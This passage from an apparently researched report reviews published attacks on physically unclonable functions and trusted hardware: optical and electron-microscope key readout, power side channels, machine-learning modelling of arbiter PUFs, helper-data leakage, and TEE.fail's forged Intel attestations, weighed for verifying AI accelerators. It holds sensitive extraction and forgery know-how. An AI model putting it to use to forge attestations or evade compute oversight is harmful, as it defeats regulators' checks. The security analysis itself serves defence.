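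Until 2014, the published attacks on arbiter PUFs, in which two signals race through a row of stages, were modelling attacks. In *Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs*, Tajik, Dietz and colleagues (2014) measured the signals' timing directly. They built an eight-stage PUF on the Altera MAX V, a commercial programmable chip with a 180 nm process, and timed the light emitted by the transistors at the end of each path, with an accuracy of about 6 picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

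The attack needs few measurements because each challenge bit changes the total delay by a fixed amount, whatever the other bits are. The attacker needs one reference measurement and one more for each bit, and can then predict the delay for any challenge by adding up the changes. For the challenge 00000111, Tajik and colleagues predicted a gap of 195 picoseconds between the two paths and then measured 199. Other challenges left the two signals so close together that the response would not have been reliable.

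By this reasoning, attacking a PUF with 64 stages takes 65 challenges, while an earlier modelling attack needed 2,555 challenge-response pairs for 99% accuracy. The saving is larger for designs that combine several arbiter PUFs to make modelling harder. For nine chains of 64 stages, Tajik and colleagues estimate that their method needs 585 challenges, compared with 200,000 pairs plus power measurements. The attacker doesn't need to see any responses, so hiding them inside the chip would not help.

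Tajik and colleagues put the cost of their setup at about €30,000. Each measurement repeated the same challenge 50 million times, which took about 12.5 seconds, and the attacker had to have the opened chip in the laboratory. Their PUF had no arbiter, so they inferred the responses from the delays and never compared them with real output bits. The figures for longer PUFs were calculated rather than measured. A longer version of the study, *Photonic Side-Channel Analysis of Arbiter PUFs* (2016), added experiments on a 60 nm FPGA.

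This is a serious problem for a system that identifies chips by their PUF responses, but it matters little for an attestation key, which would normally come from a weak PUF.

### Reading a key from registers at 60 nm

FPGAs load their configuration from outside each time they start and decrypt it with a secret key. Some designs store that key only in scrambled form and unscramble it with a PUF's output at start-up, much as Caliptra can do with a device secret in fuses. In *No Place to Hide*, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues (2016) built a small version of this arrangement on an Altera Cyclone IV, a commercial 60 nm FPGA.

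Lohrke and colleagues' design used 8-bit values. The chip compared the stored, scrambled key (10101101) with the PUF output (11011011) bit by bit, writing a 1 wherever they differed, which gave the working key 01110110. All three values passed through registers, which hold data while a circuit works on it. The researchers read all three from laser light reflected off the back of the chip, without touching a wire. They also recovered the working key from a second version of the circuit that handled one bit at a time.

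They then measured the speed of one of the PUF's own oscillators. Raising the laser's power shifted its frequency by about 0.15%. They argue that this would not stop an attacker, because the PUF's output depends only on which oscillator is faster and the same laser power would shift them all alike. They did not measure the other oscillators or reconstruct the PUF's full output this way.

The big assumption is that the attacker knows roughly where the registers are. Lohrke and colleagues had placed the registers themselves. On a commercial chip, the attacker would have to find them, which Lohrke and colleagues concede might be challenging in a dense, purpose-built circuit. The technique also requires the chip to repeat the same calculation many times, which the test design did nothing to prevent.

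### A PUF whose key survives without power

An SRAM PUF's fingerprint disappears when the power goes off, but an oxide-breakdown PUF's fingerprint remains. Each cell has two identically designed transistors, each containing a thin insulating layer of oxide. During set-up, a high voltage strains both layers until one breaks down. Chance and tiny manufacturing differences determine which one breaks, and that decides whether the cell represents 0 or 1. Because the damage is permanent, the response is extremely stable and the design doesn't need error correction.

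Saraza-Canflanca, Fodor and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Oxide-Breakdown-Based PUF*, used an electron microscope to read the bits of one sample made in a commercial 28 nm process. After a contractor removed the chip's metal wiring, the contacts of broken transistors appeared darker than those of intact ones, although designers had argued that the two look the same under a microscope. Software that compared the two transistors in each cell got 1,503 of 1,504 bits right. The group, from the Belgian research centre imec and the university KU Leuven, includes several of the PUF's original designers.

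An attacker would not know which bit was wrong, but could identify the doubtful ones. The team treated a bit as doubtful if the two transistors in its cell looked similar. Only seven bits were doubtful, and all the others were correct. Seven unknown bits leave 2⁷ = 128 possible keys, which a computer can try almost instantly.

Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues say that this method requires metal contacts on the transistors' diffusion regions (the areas where current enters and leaves), with at least two in each cell so that the attacker can compare them. A layout without these contacts might resist the method. The team also had the circuit's layout to guide the analysis. They did not test NeoPUF, a commercial product that relies on a similar breakdown between paired transistors.

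The attack destroys the chip, but an owner who wants to sign false attestations needs only the key. Preparing the chip for the microscope also removes the wiring that any active defence would need, and the chip needs no power during the scan.

### Results from 2018 to 2025

The evidence on processes newer than 28 nm comes from key storage other than PUFs. *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018) reports reading the decryption key from the battery-backed memory of a commercial 20 nm Xilinx FPGA. The attack used the same heating effect that Nedospasov and colleagues had used on microcontrollers made with much older processes.

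Fused keys can also be vulnerable to physical attack. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) at the security company IOActive used an ion beam to read antifuses in a mass-market 40 nm microcontroller. Antifuses are a type of one-time-programmable memory that stores bits by breaking down oxide. After practising on blank chips, the team needed one target, a day of preparation and a few hours with the instrument. Their basic method reads two neighbouring rows at once and shows a 1 where either row has a 1, though they think an attacker could separate the rows. IOActive (2025) identifies the memory as a Synopsys design and considers it highly likely that every product using that design on the same process is vulnerable.

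*Chypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that lowers a chip's supply voltage until its clock stops, while the data inside stays in place for an attacker to read. In September 2025 the chip maker Microchip (2025) warned that the technique affects its PolarFire SoC, a commercial chip that combines an FPGA with processors. The chip derives its root key from a PUF, and the keys that protect its configuration are derived from that root key. Microchip wrote that an attacker could gain access to the chip's storage elements while the clock is stopped, and that the company was still assessing what this meant for the configuration's security. It did not report that anyone had extracted a PUF key.

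### Why a short-lived key is still exposed

Apart from the oxide-breakdown study, the attacks on PUFs described above all target a circuit with the power on. A PUF-derived key has to exist somewhere in the circuit while the chip uses it to sign. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2014) review attacks on SRAM PUFs in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* and list three openings. An attacker can measure the physical differences that produce the response, read the response, or ignore the PUF and take the key or the decrypted data from the circuits that use them. They conclude that against an attacker who can probe a chip's wires, a PUF adds "only a layer of obfuscation".

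Synopsys replies that its keys are present for only a very short time. This makes the attack harder, but the attacker owns the chip and controls its power supply. The PUF produces the same key each time the chip starts, so the attacker can repeat the attack as many times as necessary, unless the chip limits how often it will start. *Chypnosis* also weakens Synopsys's argument, because a key that normally lasts for microseconds lasts much longer if someone can stop the clock at the right moment.

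A PUF still gives some protection. An attacker who wants an SRAM PUF's key has to open the package, expose the silicon and keep the chip working throughout, whereas a key in permanent memory can be read from a chip that no longer works. Sensors on a running chip can also detect the intrusion and erase the key.

The evidence suggests that the common types of PUF do not work as tamper sensors, although people have sometimes expected them to. Helfmeier and colleagues report in their review that an attacker can remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM PUF's response. Lohrke and colleagues cite similar findings for ring oscillators. Coating PUFs are an exception, because their response comes from a protective layer that an attacker would have to damage. Helfmeier and colleagues write that tamper evidence for other PUFs is "generally assumed and seldom verified".

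Manufacturers design PUFs to tolerate disturbances, including those an attacker causes, partly because customers want the same key in summer and winter for many years. Synopsys states that its error correction would still recover the right key with 25% of the bits wrong, failing less than once in a billion attempts. By that figure, tampering that flipped one cell in ten could go unnoticed on a chip near its enrolment temperature.

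### Synopsys's claims of resistance

Synopsys wrote in July 2024 that "dedicated security labs" and customers' security teams had analysed its own SRAM PUF against various invasive and non-invasive attacks "without revealing any weaknesses". According to Synopsys, attacks with scanning electron microscopes, lasers, focused ion beams and probes all failed, and side-channel attacks revealed nothing sensitive.

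The company does not name the labs or the customers, and it cites no test report. It also doesn't say which chips the testers examined, what process those chips used, how long they spent or what they would have counted as a success. The same article cites published papers for the company's error correction and its method of countering ageing.

Labs that evaluate security chips usually keep their detailed findings confidential, so the lack of a public report isn't suspicious in itself. Some of the customers had good reason to examine the PUF closely, since Synopsys says it protects payment cards and military equipment and is in hundreds of millions of devices. The claim is also compatible with the published attacks, because Synopsys sells its PUF with countermeasures built in, whereas the researchers who read SRAM PUFs in 2013 attacked ordinary microcontroller memory.

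However, Synopsys sells the PUF both as a dedicated circuit that a chip designer includes from the start and as software that a manufacturer can add to an existing product through a firmware update, using the memory already there. Software can't put a physical barrier around that memory, so the software version seems closer to what the researchers attacked. Synopsys does not say which version the labs tested.

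Similar assurances about other hardware have failed when tested publicly. Zonenberg and colleagues note that vendors had promoted antifuses for years as much harder to read than other memories. The designers of oxide-breakdown PUFs had believed that a microscope would not reveal the key. An SRAM PUF stores its secret differently from either, so neither failure shows that Synopsys is wrong. But they give a regulator reason to ask for the test reports before relying on Synopsys's claim, especially if the regulator and the chip's owner are on opposite sides of a treaty.

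### Commercial products and research circuits

The table lists the six main experiments in which researchers recovered a PUF's secret, or measured what determines it, by opening the chip.

| Year | PUF type | Chip | Process | Who set up the PUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Ring oscillator | Commercial FPGA | – | Researchers |
| 2013 | SRAM, cloned | Commercial microcontroller | About 600 nm | Researchers |
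| 2013 | SRAM, read by laser | Two commercial microcontrollers | About 600 and 300 nm | Researchers |
| 2014 | Arbiter | Commercial programmable chip | 180 nm | Researchers |
| 2016 | Ring oscillator | Commercial FPGA | 60 nm | Researchers |
| 2024 | Oxide breakdown | Research test chip | 28 nm | Researchers |

In five of the six experiments, the researchers bought an ordinary chip and put their own PUF on it. The 2024 experiment used a chip made for research. None of the six attacked a commercial PUF with any defences its vendor had added. Attacks did extract data from three commercial devices, the Infineon controller, the Xilinx FPGA and the 40 nm microcontroller, but those devices stored the data in other kinds of memory.

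This could mean that commercial PUFs are harder to read. It could also mean that academics prefer targets they can configure and write about freely, while the labs that test commercial PUFs don't publish. Published work doesn't show which explanation is right, so it supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that a well-equipped lab can read the common types of PUF when nothing protects them.

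## What can be learned about a PUF without opening the chip?

Opening a chip requires a specialised laboratory and may destroy the chip, so an attacker would prefer to leave it closed. A closed chip can still leak information through its power use, emissions and timing while it regenerates a key, through the responses a strong PUF sends out, and through its helper data.

### Side channels during key regeneration

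A transistor draws extra power when it switches, so a chip's power use depends slightly on the data it handles. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) surveys the ways to exploit this. Typically, the attacker tries different guesses for part of the secret, predicts the chip's power use for each, and picks the one whose predictions best match the measurements. Some attacks need no physical access, because software can read the power use of certain processors.

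A chip with a PUF handles secret data in the PUF circuit, the error correction and the signing circuit. The signing circuit does the same work when the key comes from fuses, so a PUF adds two places where the secret can leak.

In *Side-channel analysis of PUFs and fuzzy extractors* (2011), Merli, Schuster and colleagues attacked the error correction and extracted a PUF-derived key from a fuzzy extractor running on an FPGA. But Rührmair, Xu and colleagues point out in *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2014) that the attack works only against certain error-correction modules.

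Mispan and colleagues describe another attack, which relied on altering the helper data of a ring-oscillator PUF in a 90 nm FPGA. The attackers recovered every bit of the corrected response from 10,000 recordings of the chip's electromagnetic emissions during key regeneration. If each recording needed a restart and each restart took a minute, making the recordings would take about a week.

Ring-based PUFs are a natural target because each ring oscillates at its own frequency, and the frequencies determine the response. *Side-Channel Analysis and Countermeasures for Physical Unclonable Functions* (Tebelmann, 2023) studied two other ring-based designs, the Loop PUF and the TERO PUF. In some of the Loop PUF experiments, the power sensor was a circuit on the same FPGA as the PUF. Someone renting part of a shared FPGA could in principle use such a sensor without physical access to the device.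 Tebelmann also designed countermeasures, such as randomising the order of the measurements and interleaving them, but only some transfer to other PUFs.

An SRAM PUF doesn't oscillate, since each cell settles once at power-up, but Zeitouni and others found a different leak, according to Mispan and colleagues. SRAM loses its contents gradually after the power goes off, and if power returns early enough, some cells keep their old values instead of settling into the fingerprint. Zeitouni's group used this effect to recover the secret key from SRAM PUFs on 65 nm chips, assuming that the attacker could first write known values into the PUF's memory and that the system used the key to authenticate messages.

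The attack took about two months of processor time, which Mispan and colleagues consider impractical. A 64-core server could do the same work in about a day if the computation divides evenly. The attacker must also write to the PUF's memory and control the power precisely, and these requirements seem to protect the PUF better than the computing time does. A chip can prevent the writing by giving the PUF its own memory that no other circuit or program can write to.

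Designers can also reduce the leakage from error correction. *Timing Attack Resilient Decoding Algorithms for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2016) presents methods that resist attacks based on how long the correction takes, but notes that power analysis requires separate protection. Judging by its title, *Early RTL Analysis for SCA Vulnerability in Fuzzy Extractors* (2020) looks for leaks while the circuit is still a design. Attacks are also harder when the attacker can record only one run instead of thousands. Tebelmann used simulations to explore the limits of single-run attacks on BCH codes, a family of error-correcting codes common in PUF designs.

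None of these experiments attacked a commercial PUF with its vendor's protections in place, so they neither confirm nor refute Synopsys's claim that side-channel tests of its SRAM PUF revealed nothing sensitive.

### Why an arbiter PUF can be learned

Identifying a chip by its responses works only if nobody can predict its response to a new challenge. An arbiter PUF's responses are easy to predict because a short formula with fixed numbers describes the whole device.

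Each stage of the PUF gives one of the two racing signals a small lead. The challenge bit for that stage either sends the signals straight on (written as +1) or crosses them (written as −1). Crossing the signals turns a lead into a deficit, so the effect of an early stage on the finish depends on whether the number of crossings from that stage onward is odd or even.

Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, write the response of a PUF with N stages as

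r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N).

The response is the sign of the weighted sum Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the fixed delay difference of stage i and xᵢ is the product of the challenge bits from stage i to the end. Anyone who knows the challenge can compute these products.

A PUF with three stages might have weights of 5, −3 and 1. For the challenge (+1, −1, +1), the products are x₁ = −1, x₂ = −1 and x₃ = +1. The sum is −5 + 3 + 1 = −1, so the response is negative. An attacker who sees this response learns only that −w₁ − w₂ + w₃ is below zero. Every further challenge-response pair adds another inequality, and a few thousand inequalities leave little room for the weights to vary. Standard machine-learning methods are very good at finding weights that satisfy them.

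The number of challenges is therefore a poor guide to security. A 64-stage arbiter PUF has 2⁶⁴ challenges, but *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (Becker, 2015) uses a more exact model that describes it with 65 weights. A formula of this type with 64 inputs can describe fewer than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ different devices, so the PUF can't contain more than 4,096 bits of randomness, however many responses it gives.

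As early as 2004, researchers used a model to predict the responses of a real 64-stage arbiter PUF, made on a 180 nm process, with about 97% accuracy.

### Combining several arbiter PUFs

Designers responded by making the formula more complicated. The most popular design, the XOR arbiter PUF, runs several arbiter PUFs, or chains, on the same challenge and outputs 1 if an odd number of them give 1. An attacker who sees only the combined output can't tell what any single chain gave.

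*Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), by Ulrich Rührmair and five co-authors, was the first thorough test of these designs. The team modelled XOR arbiter PUFs with five chains, and two other popular variants, with about 99% accuracy. They first got these results on simulated PUFs and later confirmed them on real chips. However, the number of challenge-response pairs they needed grew exponentially with the number of chains. They concluded that an XOR arbiter PUF with enough chains could withstand these attacks, and later work recommended eight chains of 512 stages as secure.

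That conclusion applied to attackers who use only the responses. Rührmair and colleagues themselves undermined it in 2014 by adding side channels. Power use and timing can show how many of the chains gave a 1, though not which ones, and the team adapted their learning method to use this count. They modelled FPGA-based PUFs with up to 16 chains. For 16 chains of 512 stages, they needed 410,000 pairs and 102 hours on one processor core to reach 96.5% accuracy. Training time grew roughly with the cube of the PUF's size instead of exponentially.

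The power measurements were noisier than the timing measurements, so the power attack reached only 128 stages. The timing attack depended on measuring circuits that the team built into the FPGA, which an attacker couldn't add to a finished chip. The experiments show that the leak exists, but they are weaker evidence of how easily someone could exploit it in a product.

### Instability as a source of information

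Becker's attack on XOR arbiter PUFs needs no such equipment. It uses the noise in the responses, following an idea that Delvaux and Verbauwhede tested in 2013.

If the two signals in an arbiter PUF arrive almost together, noise can change the winner, so the same challenge sometimes gives 0 and sometimes 1. A more stable response therefore suggests a larger gap between the arrival times. Delvaux and Verbauwhede measured how consistently a 65 nm arbiter PUF repeated its responses, used this to estimate its delays, and predicted its responses with more than 85% accuracy. This was slightly worse than ordinary modelling, as Rührmair and colleagues note, but it required no machine learning.

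Becker realised that instability reveals much more about an XOR arbiter PUF. If any one chain is close to a tie, the combined response is unstable too. The attacker can therefore look for a single chain that explains some of the instability, treat the others as noise, and repeat for the next chain. Each extra chain adds some noise and one more round of work, but doesn't multiply the difficulty.

The table gives Becker's results for simulated PUFs with 128 stages, using a different set of challenges for each chain.

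| Chains | How often the PUF repeats its response | Challenge-response pairs | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 20,000 | 99.0% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 150,000 | 97.6% |
| 8 | 86.2% | 300,000 | 95.3% |
| 16 | 76.0% | 500,000 | 90.8% |
| 32 | 63.7% | 2,000,000 | 83.6% |

The second column also shows that responses become less repeatable as chains are added, so designers can't keep adding them. A PUF with 32 chains repeats its response less than two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance, so it is a poor identifier even if nobody attacks it. Becker confirmed the attack on measurements from real chips, with up to 32 responses combined into each output bit.

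The attack needs more data when the PUF is less noisy. For eight chains, Becker needed 2.5 million pairs when a single chain repeated its response 99.8% of the time, compared with 300,000 at 98%. Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues proved that a chip can keep an XOR arbiter PUF with any number of chains stable by running each chain many times and taking a majority vote. They wrote that they knew of no attack that could model their design in a feasible time by only querying the PUF. Their claim doesn't cover attackers who also measure power or timing.

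### A commercial tag cloned in 2015

Becker also attacked a commercial PUF used in radio tags marketed for access control, payments and protection against counterfeits. Each tag contained a single 64-stage arbiter PUF. To produce each output bit, the tag ran four shuffled versions of a challenge through the PUF and combined the results.

The attacker needed to hold a reader within about 5 centimetres of the tag for less than 200 milliseconds, long enough to collect 1,024 response bits. In about 40 seconds, a laptop used these bits to build a model that predicted 85.8% of the responses. The tags repeated their responses only 87.5% of the time, and any checker has to tolerate that much error, so the model was good enough to pass. The attack worked on all ten tags Becker tried. A programmable card costing under $25 then passed as a genuine tag in the vendor's test software.

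Becker had an advantage because this test software revealed the PUF's design. But a design is hard to keep secret once a product is on sale, and the attack needed no other secret. Becker's simple set-up could also collect more than 5,000 response bits a second, so an owner who kept a device for weeks could gather billions. Many published security analyses had assumed that an attacker would have fewer than a million.

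Helfmeier and colleagues reasonably object that some real systems may prevent attackers from collecting enough challenge-response pairs. The objection is weaker in AI governance, where the attacker owns the chip and could query any strong PUF whose interface is open to them, including a GPU fingerprint used as one.

### Later designs and how they fared

Since 2015, designers have repeatedly proposed PUFs to resist modelling, and attackers have broken many of them within a few years. Fei and colleagues give two examples. The interpose PUF, which inserts the response of one PUF into the challenge of another, appeared in 2018 and was broken in 2020. The heterogeneous feed-forward PUF, in which the results of early races alter the settings of later stages, appeared in 2020 and was broken in 2024. Mispan and colleagues describe a "double arbiter" design that an older learning method could predict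 with only 57% accuracy, little better than chance, but that a neural network running on an $800 graphics card predicted with 85% accuracy.

Marcarelli and Rezaei (2026) likewise observe in *TroPUF* that a more complex design isn't necessarily harder to learn. Passing statistical tests doesn't provide much assurance either. Fei and colleagues note that modelling attacks have broken designs whose responses were well balanced and looked random.

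A new PUF design often looks safer than it is, because attack methods refined over years on older PUFs may not work on it until someone adapts them. A failed attack may therefore be weak evidence that the design is secure.

*InterPUF* (2026) proposes a PUF for interposers, the layers that connect several small chips inside one package. In a simulation of five devices, a standard learning method trained on 8,000 pairs predicted new responses with about 52% accuracy, close to chance. But Becker needed 300,000 pairs to attack an eight-way version of the commercial tag's PUF with the same method. The InterPUF result is therefore little reason to think the design would resist an attacker with more data or a better method.

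*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends that designers report how many pairs an attacker needs to reach a given accuracy, as well as the accuracy itself. Fei and colleagues try to estimate predictability without running attacks. They consider all the PUFs that could have produced the observed pairs and estimate how strongly those candidates agree on the next response. If nearly all of them agree, an attacker can in principle predict that response, even if no one has written a program to do so.

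Fei and colleagues applied their method to the configurable tristate PUF, which routes each challenge through different internal circuits. They put "secure" in quotation marks when describing its current status, because the evidence for its security had been largely empirical. Given the history, a regulator shouldn't treat a lack of published attacks on it as strong evidence that it is secure.

Another approach is to keep raw responses on the chip. The resistive-memory PUF that Garrard and colleagues built hashes its response together with a nonce, and the server checks the hash against the response it expects. The hash matters because the PUF's comparisons aren't independent. Suppose cell A on the first chip has a higher resistance than cell B on the second, B has a higher resistance than C on the first, and C has a higher resistance than D on the second. A must then have a higher resistance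 than D, so an attacker who saw the raw results of the first three comparisons could predict the fourth.

This protection requires the PUF to be very reliable or to correct its errors before hashing, since a single wrong bit would change the hash. Garrard and colleagues avoided error correction by excluding unstable cells, which brought the error rate below 0.03%. The server also needs detailed measurements of each device. Becker warns that in such schemes generally, anyone with enough information to predict a PUF's responses can impersonate it, so the verifier has to protect that information like a secret key.

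### What helper data reveals

Public helper data is safe if enough randomness remains after an attacker has read it. Engineers measure this randomness as entropy, in bits. For a key, the most useful version is based on the attacker's best guess. A key has 128 bits of entropy if the best guess is right with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸. The condition for a safe key is

entropy of the PUF's response − information revealed by the helper data ≥ length of the key.

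The three-cell example in the first section just meets this condition, since 3 − 2 = 1. More generally, if an error-correcting code spreads k secret bits over n cells, the helper data can reveal up to n − k bits about the response. If the cells are perfectly random, this leaves k bits unknown, which is exactly enough to protect the k secret bits.

Real cells may be biased, like the memory described earlier that starts up with about 42% ones. If a designer used that memory with a code that repeats each key bit over five cells, the helper data would leave two possible patterns for each group of five, one with every bit of the other flipped. Since the cells favour 0, the attacker would guess the pattern with more zeros.

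Assuming independent cells, this guess is right about 65% of the time instead of 50%. The chance of guessing a whole 128-bit key this way is 0.65¹²⁸, or about 1 in 2⁸⁰, so the key has only about 80 bits of min-entropy.

More repetition makes the problem worse, because the redundancy that lets the chip average out noise also lets an attacker exploit a slight bias. In the earlier example, simple repetition needed 31 cells per key bit to make failures rare. With that many cells, the guess at each bit is right about 82% of the time. The best guess at the whole key would then have about a 1 in 170 billion chance of being correct, which is roughly 37 bits of entropy. An attacker could test that many keys on ordinary hardware, starting with the most likely.

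The remedy mentioned earlier, reading more cells and compressing the result, would work here. With five cells per group, each group contributes about 0.63 bits, so a 128-bit key needs at least 205 groups, or 1,025 cells, instead of 640. That is a small amount of memory, so a designer who has measured the bias can easily correct for it. The danger is in wrongly assuming that the cells are unbiased or independent.

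An arbiter PUF fails the condition in a more basic way if a chip corrects and uses many of its responses. "Controlled" PUFs do this, and reveal only a hash of several corrected responses to try to prevent modelling. Becker reports that an attacker can still model the PUF, because the helper data gives enough information about the responses' reliability. The designers couldn't rely on the condition because a 64-stage arbiter PUF has at most 4,096 bits of randomness, and with a five-cell repetition code, the helper data for about 5,000 responses could reveal that many bits.

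The condition also assumes that the helper data is genuine. An attacker who can change it can watch how the chip reacts to different versions, and each reaction may reveal something new about the secret. Rührmair and colleagues cite two 2013 papers by Delvaux and Verbauwhede on such attacks, one of them on several ring-oscillator PUFs. A chip can defend itself by checking, before it uses the key, that nobody has altered its helper data. Designs that do this are called robust fuzzy extractors.

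Unaltered helper data alone did not reveal an SRAM PUF's key in any of these published cases, which all involved arbiter PUFs, altered data or an additional side channel. The calculation for biased memory shows that such a leak is possible, and a verifier could rule it out by asking the manufacturer for measurements of the memory's bias.

### Weak and strong PUFs compared

Modelling attacks don't apply to a weak PUF whose output stays inside the chip. Helfmeier and colleagues add that each SRAM cell is nearly independent of its neighbours, so knowing some of the bits wouldn't let an attacker predict the rest. Signatures made with an attestation key derived from such a PUF do leave the chip, but if the signature scheme is sound, nobody can work out the key from them.

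This protection can fail if a designer uses SRAM for challenge and response. Garrard and colleagues warn that if a device sends out hashes of chosen parts of its SRAM fingerprint without adding a nonce, an attacker who controls the challenges could map the whole fingerprint by comparing the hashes. The chip must therefore keep these hashes inside, as well as the output itself.

| Source of leakage | Weak PUF used to regenerate a key | Strong PUF used to identify a chip |
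|---|---|---|
| Power, emissions and timing | Attackers recovered keys or responses from FPGA designs, and a key from SRAM PUFs on 65 nm chips under strong assumptions | Power and timing made XOR arbiter PUFs with up to 16 chains learnable on FPGAs |
| Challenge-response pairs | No threat while the output and its plain hashes stay inside the chip | The main threat: 1,024 response bits were enough to clone a commercial tag |
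| Helper data | Safe if enough entropy remains and the chip rejects altered data; biased memory can break the condition | Can expose which responses are unstable, even if the chip hashes them |

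## Do these results carry over to AI accelerators in data centres?

Researchers attacked PUFs on small chips in their own laboratories, with no time limit. An AI accelerator is a much larger chip made with a newer process, and it normally runs in a guarded building. Some of these differences would hinder an attacker, but others matter less than they seem to.

### Who holds the chip

Most attacks on PUFs require the attacker to have physical possession of the device, but someone who rents accelerators from a cloud company only sends programs to them over a network.

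A customer can still attack through software. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) relays a report on two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both use Rowhammer, an effect in which a program accesses one part of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring parts. GeForge gave the researchers full control of a computer containing an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. They said that both attacks could do the same with the RTX 6000, a workstation card. But control of the host computer doesn't give the attacker the GPU's signing key, and NVIDIA's large data-centre accelerators use a different type of memory. The attacks are therefore weak evidence that a customer could forge a GPU's attestation.

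In AI governance, the suspected attacker is usually the chip's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that chip security has mostly protected users, whereas here the users could be the attackers. PUF researchers' assumption that the attacker has physical possession of the chip therefore holds. An owner with thousands of accelerators of the same model can also practise an attack on spares.

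NVIDIA didn't design its GPUs for this situation. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a finding by the research organisation RAND that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". That fits NVIDIA's published threat model.

Blockchain companies faced the same problem earlier. Some blockchain networks let anyone contribute a server if its processor attests that the right software is running in a trusted execution environment. This attestation is meant to protect the network from dishonest operators, but the operator has physical possession of the processor. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes this problem and proposes using PUFs to secure the root of trust. It pairs them with masking, which mixes random numbers into a calculation so that the chip's power use reveals less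 about secret data.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues described in *TEE.fail* an attack that an untrusted operator could use against these networks. By recording the traffic between an Intel server's processor and its main memory, they recovered an attestation key, even though Intel's own system rated the server as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a false report that any software they chose was running under Intel's protection. They believe this is the first such extraction from a fully trusted machine using TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines.

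The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had cited about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, and *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that they also need control of its operating system. A cloud customer has neither, but the server's owner has both.

The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys belonging to a customer's program inside a protected virtual machine on a current AMD processor, but not the key the processor uses to sign attestations. An operator could steal a customer's secrets this way, but the published result doesn't include forged AMD attestations.

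They didn't extract any key from an NVIDIA GPU either, and didn't need to. Because they could forge the Intel part of the evidence, they could present a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own. This let them run AI workloads with no protection while the check on NVIDIA's confidential computing still passed. The GPU's attestation was therefore only as reliable as the main processor's.

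Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *SoK*, surveyed 51 designs for trusted execution on accelerators and found that 42 also rely on the main processor's trusted environment. At least two of the 51, both for FPGAs, use a PUF for attestation. One of them relies on SGX, an older Intel technology that TEE.fail also defeated on servers. A PUF in the accelerator doesn't stop an attacker from forging the processor's part of the evidence.

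In the Intel result, the researchers got the attestation key because protected software was using it, and that software's working data passes through the server's main memory. They did not open the chip or read the fuses holding the secrets that Intel's attestation keys trace back to. No PUF was involved, but a key derived from one and used in the same way would have been just as exposed. NVIDIA's GPU key should be safer from this method because software never handles it.

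In its *TEE.fail* announcement of 28 October 2025, Intel acknowledged that the research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors and its Xeon 6 line, and said that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD took the same view and planned no mitigation, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no known use of the attack outside research. Both companies had responded the same way to two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Those attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

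Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues attribute the weakness to a design trade-off. Intel's earlier design for personal computers encrypted memory more strongly but supported only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that protection so that the server version could support a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

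Schneier objects that physical access is what secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. Intel and AMD reply, in effect, that the cloud operator provides the physical security and the customer has to choose an operator it trusts. This arrangement is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, but it doesn't work for a regulator that is checking the operator.

Some blockchain projects have since begun to check that a server is in a known, secure cloud, or to accept only listed processors in such clouds. This works for them because a third party guards the building. A regulator could use the same kind of check to confirm that a server is in its owner's data centre, but the owner could still tamper with it there.

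### Smaller transistors

TEE.fail shows that owners can forge attestations from some current servers without opening a chip. But to forge attestations signed with the GPU's own key, an attacker would probably have to extract that key from the GPU, and whether that is practical depends on how the GPU is built.

The strongest obstacle to carrying these results over to an AI accelerator is the small size of its transistors. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) argues that at 7 nm and below, it becomes very difficult to see individual gates, the small circuits that perform logic operations, with optical instruments. It contrasts this with an earlier experiment that used a laser to read a key from a 28 nm FPGA.

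The obstacle is diffraction, which limits how finely light can be focused. Silicon is transparent only to infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,000 nm or more. The smallest spot is roughly the wavelength divided by twice the refractive index of the material, which for silicon is about 3.5:

1,000 nm ÷ (2 × 3.5) ≈ 140 nm.

An SRAM cell made with a 28 nm process is very roughly 350 nm across, so a spot of this size can distinguish one part of the cell from another. On a 5 nm process, the cell is only about 145 nm across, so the spot covers nearly all of it.

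This argument is based on physics, not on a failed attack on a 7 nm chip, and it applies only to optical attacks. Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues read their oxide-breakdown PUF with an electron microscope, and power measurements don't require seeing the transistors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper and that side-channel methods keep improving.

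None of the experiments described earlier used a chip made on a process newer than 20 nm. The evidence therefore favours the defender against optical attacks, but is very limited for other methods.

### Finding the right part of a large chip

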